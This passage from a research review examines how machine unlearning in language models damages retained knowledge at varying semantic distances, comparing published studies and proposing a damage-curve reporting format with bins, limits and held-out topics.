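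The researchers used gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that teach the model to refuse. One fine-tunes it to answer "I don't know", and the other, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it to prefer a refusal to the original answer. They adjusted the training so that the model forgot a similar amount with each method. The score for each set averages four measures of answer quality, including word overlap and the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the drop in this score as a percentage of its original value.

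| Method | Related people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| "I don't know" | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

The same-form questions lost the most under every method, but part of the gap comes from their higher starting score, which was 0.770 compared with 0.712 for related people. After gradient ascent, the two sets scored 0.375 and 0.411 respectively. The same-form set therefore lost 0.094 more, and the difference in starting scores accounts for 0.058 of that. If unlearning lowers the scores on all short questions to a similar level, the set that starts highest will show the largest drop.

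Chang and Lee say the pattern also holds for TOFU's invented authors, but the scores in their appendix contradict this. Same-form questions lost less than the other authors' questions under gradient ascent (35% against 42%), DPO (42% against 55%) and "I don't know" training (64% against 71%). Under NPO, both sets lost 61%. With only 34 questions in each set, these results are weak evidence in either direction.

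The paraphrase test suggests a different explanation for the results on real people. Chang and Lee had GPT-4o reword each question three times and kept the questions that the original model could still answer in every version. The reworded same-form questions lost 56% under gradient ascent and 58% under NPO, while the other reworded questions lost 49% under both. Rewording should have removed much of the shared form, so the remaining gap probably has another cause.

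The kind of fact may explain some of the damage. Questions that look alike once the names are hidden usually ask for the same thing, such as a date of birth. Removing many birth dates could make the model worse at giving any birth date, however the question is worded. Starting scores may also explain some of it, because the reworded sets began at 0.70 and 0.62 but both ended at 0.31 under gradient ascent.

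Chang and Lee also asked questions of the same form about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. Under gradient ascent, scores on these questions fell by 79–84%, compared with 51% for questions about people. All the removed facts were about people, so if damage decreased with distance in meaning, the questions about people should have been hit hardest. However, the model knew the other subjects less well before the removal, and the appendix lists identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in all four categories, which looks like a copying error, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

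Finally, they used each of the three sets as a retain set in training. The table averages the scores over the four unlearning methods and two ways of training on retained questions. The first row averages the runs without a retain set.

| Retain set in training | Related people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Related people | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Same profession | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
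| Same form | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Training on same-form questions helped all three sets, while training on people from the same profession did not help with questions about that profession. The same sets appear to have been used for both training and testing, so some of the gain on the same-form set may come from practice on the test questions, but that can't explain the gains on the other two sets. Even the best average, 0.37, is less than half of the original 0.77, so choosing the right questions repaired only a small part of the damage.

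### Private facts and gradients

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied facts that have almost no topic in common. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on Enron emails released by a US regulator. Every test question used the same template, asking for a private detail about a named person. They then unlearned some of the private facts and measured how much the model forgot of the others.

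A developer would want the other private facts to disappear too, so the spread is welcome here, but it probably works the same way as damage to knowledge that should stay. Before unlearning, the model revealed 14.5% of the private details when asked directly. After gradient ascent on a fifth of them, it revealed 0.5% of that fifth and 0.4% of the rest, so by this measure the loss was as large outside the forget set as inside it.

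Some of the remaining facts still lost more probability than others. Chen and colleagues compared each fact's drop in log probability with three measures of closeness to the forget set:

- Closeness in the network of who emailed whom had a correlation of about −0.05 with forgetting. One well-connected person's address even became more probable after unlearning.
- The inner product of gradients had a correlation of 0.73 under gradient ascent and 0.55 under NPO.
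- Similarity of internal representations had no meaningful correlation at the first layer. The correlation emerged around layer 16 and reached 0.36 at the last layer.

The first result is weak evidence against semantic distance in general, because emailing each other daily hardly makes two colleagues' addresses related in meaning. It does show that distance in a graph of real relationships can be useless for predicting damage to some kinds of knowledge, even when the damage spreads widely.

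The gradient result fits the one-step calculation given earlier. However, inner products grow with gradient length, and a fact with a long gradient changes a lot under almost any update. The correlation of 0.73 may therefore partly reflect how fragile a fact is rather than how close it is to the removed knowledge. Chen and colleagues chose the inner product over cosine similarity because it keeps the length. Reporting both measures would help separate the two explanations.

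They also used gradients to choose what to unlearn, running gradient ascent on only the 10% of private facts whose gradients had the largest inner product with the average gradient. An attacker who fine-tuned the resulting model could recover 32% of the private details, about the same as after unlearning a random half. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because changing the selection changed the outcome.

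### Popular and rare facts

Popularity is another factor that might explain the damage instead of distance. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called UNLamb from 11,600 questions about facts in Wikidata. They measured a fact's popularity by its subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. After fine-tuning Llama models on all the questions, they removed either the most or the least popular tenth.

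The table shows the eight-billion-parameter model's losses in percentage points of word overlap with the correct answers. The "Other facts" column covers the 80% of questions in neither of the two removed groups, including those in the two columns before it.

| Method and removed facts | Removed facts | Same subject | Same answer | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, rare | 33.6 | 14.6 | 22.3 | 12.2 |
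| Gradient ascent, popular | 80.9 | 68.2 | 42.5 | 58.0 |
| NPO, rare | 20.6 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| NPO, popular | 58.9 | 22.7 | 15.5 | 15.8 |

Removing popular facts did far more damage than removing rare ones, but the model also forgot far more of them. Under NPO, the loss on other facts was 26% of the loss on the removed facts when those were rare and 27% when they were popular, so the difference in damage almost disappears after adjusting for the amount forgotten. Under gradient ascent, the share rose from 36% for rare facts to 72% for popular ones. Comparing at equal forgetting could shrink that gap too, because damage from gradient ascent may grow faster than forgetting the longer it runs.

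Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove. That matches their test on another model, Gemma 7B, where gradient ascent lowered the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. But in the Llama results above, both methods removed more of the popular facts.

The comparison also confounds popularity with when the model learned the facts. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of the facts and 0.05 on the rarest 15%. It therefore learned most of the rare facts during fine-tuning but already knew many of the popular ones.

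The "same subject" column may be a poor measure of damage to closely related knowledge. Popularity is a property of the subject, so all facts about one subject should have the same score and nearly always fall into the same group. That should leave few of them for testing. The roughly 200 questions in each of these sets may therefore be about namesakes, such as different films with the same title.

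For a damage curve, the popularity of the test topics matters more than the popularity of the removed facts, but Borisiuk and colleagues didn't sort the retained facts by popularity. They have page views for every question, so this analysis would need no new unlearning runs.

Their results do show that damage can be mostly confined to questions from the same source. Gradient ascent on popular facts lowered scores by 58 points on other facts from the same benchmark, which covered many subjects, but by only 1.1 points on MMLU. Unlike MMLU, the other facts share a question style and a fine-tuning run with the removed ones. Semantic distance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

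### Which examples does ordinary fine-tuning damage?

Fine-tuning a model on new material also damages old knowledge, and two papers have tried to predict which examples the model will get wrong afterward. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected a model's mistakes one at a time and checked which of its earlier correct answers became wrong. In one case, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about public relations made it misjudge whether two questions about losing weight were duplicates.

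Before the correction, the model scored "duplicates" 0.07 higher than "not" on the weight-loss example. The correction lowered the two scores by 0.40 and 0.26, which put "not" ahead by 0.07. On the public relations question itself, the scores of the same two words fell by 3.78 and 3.38, but this had no effect because neither word was a plausible answer there. About a tenth of the change carried over to the weight-loss example, which was enough to change the answer. The two texts have nothing obvious in common, and the weight-loss example was vulnerable mainly because its two scores were so close.

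In a larger study, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) tested directly whether similarity predicts forgetting. They fine-tuned language models on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured the rise in log perplexity on up to 140,000 texts from the models' original training data. On OLMo-1B, this rise had a correlation of −0.05 with word overlap between task and text, 0.02 with similarity of representations, and 0.06 with the inner product of gradients. Its correlation with the inner product of a text's gradient and the actual change in the weights was −0.003. The one-step approximation evidently did not hold for training runs this long.

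The damage was still far from random. Jin and Ren approximated it as

damage to text j from task i ≈ a(i) × b(j),

where a(i) is the overall strength of the task's effect and b(j) is the text's own vulnerability. This formula contains nothing about how the task and the text are related, yet it explained more than half of the variance. Adding two more products of the same kind, which allow some tasks to harm some texts more than others, raised the share to at least 69%.

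Unlearning could still differ from fine-tuning because it targets particular facts. Most of the texts were also probably far from any of the tasks, so there may have been too few close pairs for similarity to matter. Both kinds of study are consistent with distance mattering most near the target, while damage farther away depends in large part on how vulnerable each item is. To test this with the unlearning data of Su and colleagues, a researcher could predict the damage to each test set from its average damage across all removals of other subjects, then measure how much distance improves the prediction.

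A damage curve can show a clear trend and still predict individual answers poorly. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions near and far from the removed knowledge, and unlearning turns 12% of the near answers and 4% of the far answers from right to wrong. The risk is three times as high near the target, but the correlation between being near and turning wrong is only 0.15, so distance explains about 2% of the variance. A developer could reasonably use the curve to decide which subjects need more retained text, but not to predict whether the model will forget a particular fact.

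*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) found a similar split between groups and single items. Models forgot a task more thoroughly when their internal states varied less across its examples, but none of the measures the paper tried, including the model's confidence, predicted which individual examples they would forget.

### Why the studies point in different directions

A property can explain differences in damage only if it varies among the test items. Su and colleagues used encyclopedia passages on ten subjects, so topic varied much more than style. The main comparison by Chang and Lee used short questions that were apparently all about people, so the kind of fact and the wording varied more than the topic. Chen and colleagues used a single template for the Enron questions, so neither topic nor wording could explain much of the difference in damage.

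The way a model learns the facts probably matters too. Models learn facts about invented authors and private email addresses in a short fine-tuning run, often as answers to similar questions. Unlearning could then suppress the tendency to answer such questions, which would damage all the facts at once. A model learns virology from many kinds of text over a long training run, and it uses the same concepts to answer questions about immunology and vaccines. In that case, damage is more likely to depend on how closely related the topics are. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why removing a fifth of the Enron facts also removed the rest.

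Some distance measures also mix topic with form. If a researcher embeds the test questions, questions about the birth dates of a singer and a chemist may look close because they share most of their words. The researcher could then mistake an effect of wording for an effect of meaning. Measures based on internal representations can have the same problem. Dolgova and Stich, Xu and colleagues, and Dahal and colleagues found greater damage at high similarity, but that doesn't by itself show that topic is the cause.

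Embedding articles about the topics largely avoids this problem, because articles have a fairly uniform style. Rinberg and colleagues measured distance this way in RippleBench and used one language model to write all the questions, so sentence form is unlikely to explain much of the slope they found. Popularity and technical vocabulary are stronger alternative explanations, since both could change steadily with distance from a specialist topic.

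### Separating topic from sentence form

A two-by-two design can measure the effects of topic and form separately. Suppose the forget set asks when astronomers discovered each of the moons of Uranus. The test needs four groups of questions about knowledge that should stay:

| | Same form | Different form |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | In what year did astronomers discover Triton, a moon of Neptune? | Triton circles Neptune against the planet's spin. What do astronomers call such an orbit? |
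| Different topic | In what year did chemists discover radium? | Radium takes its name from a Latin word. What does that word mean? |

Invented losses show how easily an incomplete design can mislead. The figures are percentage points of accuracy.

| | Same form | Different form |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 14 | 8 |
| Different topic | 9 | 3 |

Changing the topic lowers the loss by 5 points in both columns, and changing the form lowers it by 6 points in both rows. A researcher who tested only the top left and bottom right groups would attribute the whole 11-point drop to distance. Someone who tested only the other two groups would see losses of 8 and 9 points and conclude that distance doesn't matter.

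The second comparison resembles Chang and Lee's, since their related-people and same-profession sets excluded questions of the same form. They also tested questions that shared both form and topic with the forget set, which lost the most. They had no group that shared neither form nor topic, so their results can't show how much of the damage would have occurred anyway.

Changing the form in this example also changes the kind of fact, from a date to a name or a meaning. A further group of questions can separate the two effects by keeping the date and changing the wording, for example by having the model complete a sentence about the first sighting of Triton. If performance drops as much on these questions as on the originals, the model has become worse at discovery dates. If it drops much less, the wording was responsible.

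Popularity and the original model's accuracy have to be similar in all the groups. If enough facts are available, splitting each group into famous and obscure subjects is better than matching, because it also measures the effect of popularity.

To turn the design into a curve, the researcher writes questions in both forms at every distance and plots two lines. If both fall by similar amounts, distance matters apart from form. With real data, where the groups rarely match perfectly, a regression can do the same job:

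damage = a + b × distance + c × same form + d × log(page views).

Here "same form" is 1 for questions worded like the forget set and 0 for the rest. The researcher fits the equation first with distance alone, then with all three terms. If b stays about the same, form and popularity don't explain the slope. If b shrinks towards zero, most of the apparent effect of distance came from form and popularity.

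The design needs about 1,150 independent questions per group to estimate the average effect of topic with a margin of about 2 points, assuming that about 13% of answers change in each group, 11% for the worse and 2% for the better. The margin is twice as wide when testing whether topic matters more when the form is the same, because that test compares two differences. With 300 questions per group, the margins are about 4 and 8 points, too wide to confirm the 5-point effect of topic separately for each form.

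## Reporting a curve instead of a near score and a far score

A developer choosing between two unlearned models needs to know how much accuracy each one lost at each semantic distance from the removed knowledge, even if the causes are still uncertain. A damage curve shows this, but it gives several numbers per model, and two curves can cross. In the invented example below, methods C and D remove the target knowledge equally well. The figures are accuracy losses in percentage points.

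| | Nearest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | 14 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Method D | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.6 |

The averages are almost equal, but few users would find the two models equally good. Suppose a biology teaching tool gets 40% of its questions from the nearest bin, 30% from the second, 20% from the third and 5% from each of the last two. Weighting the losses by these shares gives 7.8 points for C and 5.1 for D. For a general assistant with shares of 2, 3, 5, 20 and 70%, the weighted losses are about 0.6 points for C and 4.1 for D.

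The weights needn't be exact. C loses 8 points more than D in the nearest bin and 4 points less in the farthest. If all questions came from those two bins, C would be the better choice whenever fewer than a third came from the nearest. A developer can estimate the shares by sorting a sample of real user questions into the bins. But the most frequent questions aren't always the most important, and a hospital may care most about a kind of question it asks once a month.

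### A test with sixteen steps

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) grades retained knowledge much more finely than a near-versus-far split. Its test and training set, SUITE, covers the removal of four subjects, including the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. It sorts related questions that the model should still answer into as many as 16 tiers. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 has questions about the space shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the loss of the shuttle Columbia, then other accidents and space missions. A language model proposed the tiers and people corrected them, so the tiers are ordered but the distances between them are not measured.

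The table shows the results after Peleg and colleagues removed all four subjects, one after another, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A removed fact counts as still known if the model answers any wording of the question correctly, and the original model knew 95% of these facts. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, and JensUn++, the team's own method, trains the model to refuse. The last four columns show losses in percentage points, so negative values are gains.

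| Method | Removed facts still known, % | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 38 | 26.7 | 5.3 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| NPO | 29 | 20.0 | 11.6 | 11.8 | −0.2 |
| PDU | 33 | 13.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

A report with one score for the removed facts and one for MMLU would show no collateral damage from NPO, even though NPO lost about 12 points in the farthest tiers. Some of the gap between MMLU and those tiers could come from format, since SUITE asks for short written answers and MMLU is multiple-choice. But format can't explain the whole gap, because in a separate experiment that removed only knowledge of the Challenger disaster, NPO lost 1 point on general-knowledge questions with written answers and 9.6 on tiers 6–15.

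PDU and JensUn++ resemble C and D. PDU lost more at tier 0 and less in the far tiers, but the two models' average scores over all retained questions were nearly equal, at 51.8 and 51.6. The crossing may be due to chance, because tier 0 has only 75 questions and the 8-point gap there amounts to six of them. PDU also retained eleven times as many of the facts it was meant to remove, so this isn't a comparison at equal forgetting.

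### A minimal report

The format below is a proposal that combines the methods described so far. It is not an existing standard.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the developer wants to remove, and who will use the model |
| Distance | The measure, the embedding model or graph behind it, and the reason for choosing it |
| Bins | Their edges, the date of fixing them, the topics and questions in each, and the original model's accuracy |
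| Forgetting achieved | Accuracy on target questions before and after, in the same format as the other questions |
| Damage per bin | The loss on knowledge that should stay, with an error bar from resampling by topic |
| Far floor | The measured loss in the farthest bin |
| Half-distance | The fitted value and its error range, or a note that the data don't support a fit |
| Worst topic in each bin | Its name, its loss and its number of questions |
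| Retained data used in training | The topics and distances it covered |

Half-distance is the easiest of these to misread. For both C and D, the extra damage near the target halves within about one bin, so the half-distance alone would make the two methods look alike. But C's damage starts at 14 points and falls to zero, while D's starts at 6 and levels off at 4. A report should give the nearest loss and the far floor alongside the half-distance.

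The worst topic matters because an average can hide a subject that the model has almost lost. However, the largest of many noisy losses exaggerates the damage to that topic. Suppose every answer has a 6% chance of turning from right to wrong, whatever its topic. In a bin with 300 topics and four questions on each, about six topics would lose at least half their questions by chance. It is safer to group the topics into about ten subjects, find the worst one, and then measure its loss again on fresh questions.

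Developers also have a reason to withhold some details when the removed knowledge is hazardous. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a test showing how narrowly a method suppresses knowledge could help an attacker get around the removal through neighbouring topics. A developer could publish the loss in the nearest bins but share the topic names only with outside evaluators.

Questions that share a word with the target but not its meaning should have a separate line, since they don't fit any distance bin. SUITE includes a question about the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the seabed, after removing the Challenger disaster. In the experiment on that disaster alone, accuracy on such questions fell from 70% to 42% under gradient difference and to 56% under RMU. Peleg and colleagues found that RMU reacted to every capitalized "Challenger" but not to the lowercase word.

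### What shape should the curve have?

Rinberg and colleagues do not prescribe an ideal curve, because different uses call for different trade-offs. They suggest that a perfectly flat curve would probably be bad for their biology benchmark, since it would suppress the target too little and damage distant knowledge too much. This applies to a curve that includes the target. If the curve covers only knowledge that should stay, the best possible result is a flat line at zero loss.

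For private data, that flat line is a sensible goal. A person who asks a developer to remove their address doesn't want the model to forget their town. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the data to remove are specific and identifiable.

Hazardous knowledge is harder, because a model may be able to rebuild what it lost. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge. For example, a model might reconstruct a security exploit from basic programming concepts that are each harmless. On this view, some loss around the target is part of the removal, and a curve that dropped straight to zero could mean the model can still rebuild the target.

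The argument holds for some facts, but it doesn't justify a general slope. A fact helps to rebuild removed knowledge because of what a model can infer from it, not because it is close in meaning. The history of a disease outbreak may be very close to a hazardous topic but useless for rebuilding it. Basic programming is essential for an exploit but so widely useful that removing it would ruin the model. Facts that would allow rebuilding should count as material to remove, but losing anything else nearby is still damage.

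Losing nearby knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognize and avoid them in new situations. Removing this knowledge from a coding assistant could make its code less secure for everyone while making only a few attacks harder.

Some near loss may be unavoidable with current unlearning methods. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) removes classes from an image classifier in stages and scores adjacent and remote retained images separately. When the first stage had to preserve both groups instead of only the remote one, accuracy on the removed test images rose to 5%. This effect is small and comes from one kind of image classifier, so it hardly shows that language models must lose their knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

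### Fixing the boundary before the test

A developer who decides after the test which losses were intended can excuse almost any curve. The boundary between knowledge to remove and knowledge to keep therefore has to be written down before anyone sees the unlearned model's scores.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of when models refuse biology questions, shows how to do this by topic. It has one set for a very narrow group of the highest-risk topics, a second for research with notable potential for misuse, and a third for related biology, including harmless questions close to the boundary, such as those about commonly known facts on a risky topic. The second set is meant to be available to legitimate scientists through models with controlled access. Losing knowledge of those topics could therefore be intended in a public model but collateral damage in a laboratory's model, so a developer who serves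 both the public and laboratories needs a separate boundary and curve for each.

A similarity cutoff is a poor substitute for such decisions. Paul and colleagues checked for overlaps using a cutoff of 0.8. For most papers, the closest match among the retained questions about other papers had a similarity between about 0.45 and 0.65. The check helps catch near-duplicates, but it doesn't show whether a question at 0.6 covers knowledge that should stay.

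The first boundary will often be wrong. Barez and colleagues expect developers to adjust removal targets several times as they discover new ways harmful capabilities can appear. When the boundary moves, recomputing the old model's curve with the new labels keeps a change of definition from being mistaken for a better method.

### Setting a limit for each bin

Once the boundary is fixed, the developer can set the largest acceptable loss in each bin. Each limit should apply to the top of the error bar, because a damaging method could otherwise pass a small test by luck. The table applies two invented sets of limits to C and D, assuming a margin of 1 point in every bin.

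| | Nearest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, loss plus margin | 15 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D, loss plus margin | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Limit for the teaching tool | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Limit for the general assistant | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

For the teaching tool, D passes, but C fails in the nearest bin. For the general assistant, C passes, but D fails in the last three bins. A good result in one bin can't offset a failure in another, as it could under a weighted average.

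The rule also needs a minimum amount of forgetting. Without one, the original model would pass every test, since it has lost nothing.

Strict limits require large bins. If the margin equals the limit, a method that does no damage will fail about half the time, because random variation will push its measured loss above zero. If the margin is half the limit, the method will nearly always pass. For a limit of 2 points, that means a margin of 1 point, which requires about 2,500 questions per bin if 4% of answers change and each topic has four questions with results correlated at 0.2.

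A method must pass every bin, so one that does too much damage in any bin can pass overall only if it passes that bin by chance. Having several bins therefore doesn't make it easier for a bad method to pass, and the rule needs no correction for multiple tests. It would need one if passing a single bin were enough. But more bins give a good method more chances to fail, which is another reason to prefer five wide bins to fifty narrow ones.

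### Keeping whole topics out of training

If a developer trains on retained data from the same topics as the test, the curve will show less damage at those distances than it would on other topics.

Peleg and colleagues show how large the effect can be. In their Challenger disaster experiment, the retain set used in training contained only questions from tiers 1–5. They then tested the models on reworded versions of those questions and on new questions. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points.

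| Method | Reworded training questions, tiers 1–5 | New questions, tiers 1–5 | New questions, tiers 6–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | +17.2 | −22.4 | −28.8 |
| NPO | +48.8 | −15.2 | −9.6 |
| PDU | +18.7 | −12.0 | −13.6 |
| RMU | −1.6 | +1.6 | −2.8 |

Under NPO, accuracy on the reworded questions rose from 27.7% to 76.5% because the model had learned answers it hadn't known. These gains completely hid the damage to other knowledge in the same tiers. RMU shows no such gap, probably because it preserves the model's behaviour on retained text without teaching it the correct answers. RMU also failed to remove the target knowledge, since the model still gave every fact it was meant to remove under some wording of the question.

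New questions reduce the problem, but they may still cover the topics used in training. SUITE goes further and keeps tiers 11–15 entirely out of training. This tests whether protection extends to more distant subjects, but it makes the curve harder to interpret. When Peleg and colleagues repeated the removal of all four subjects on Ministral-3-3B, the model lost 35% of its original accuracy in tiers 1–10 and 34% in tiers 11–15 with gradient difference, and 28% in both ranges with PDU. Distance may have made no difference there, or damage may have declined with distance and training hid the decline by protecting the nearer tiers.

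Holding out whole topics in every bin would separate these explanations. The researcher first groups closely related topics, such as rhinovirus and the common cold, then uses some groups from each bin for training and the rest for testing. If the topics were split one by one, the model might be trained on the common cold and tested on rhinovirus. Training on the common cold would protect knowledge of rhinovirus almost as well as training on rhinovirus directly.

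A developer who doesn't want to leave useful topics out of the final training run can divide the groups into five parts and run unlearning five times, each time leaving out a different part and testing on it. The final model can then train on everything, while the five test runs estimate its damage on topics that no retained data covered. Su and colleagues used the same principle when they tested their damage predictor on subjects it had never seen. Five runs take a lot of compute for a large model, so the developer may have to settle for a single run with a fifth of the groups held out.

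### The case for two scores

Near and far scores have advantages over a curve. Anyone can run WMDP and MMLU and compare the scores with those in papers from 2024, and two numbers are quick to read. Curves based on different embedding models or topic pools aren't comparable. A curve also gives researchers more choices, and so more chances to pick a flattering result. Barez and colleagues consider simple measures inadequate for real safety decisions, but agree that they are useful for tracking progress because they are easy to standardize.

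Reporting the curve alongside the near and far scores keeps most of these advantages. The WMDP and MMLU scores add two lines to the report and allow comparison with older results. The report can also give the weighted loss for readers who want one number, as long as it states the weights beside it. Fixing the distance measure and the bins in advance removes most of the freedom to choose a flattering curve, but results from two laboratories won't be comparable unless they also use the same question set.

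Reporting a curve adds less work than it seems to, because it needs no extra unlearning runs unless the developer rotates the held-out topics. For one subject in SUITE, training took about an hour and a half and the whole evaluation about 45 minutes. Writing and checking several thousand questions takes far more work, but a laboratory can reuse the questions for every method it tests on the same target.

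Two scores are still a sensible first filter for a developer comparing dozens of training settings, who can use them to eliminate settings that leave the target knowledge intact or cause a large drop on MMLU. But MMLU is a poor guide for choosing among the settings that remain. In the SUITE results for Llama, NPO scored slightly above the original model on MMLU, while JensUn++, which did far less damage in every tier, scored slightly below it.
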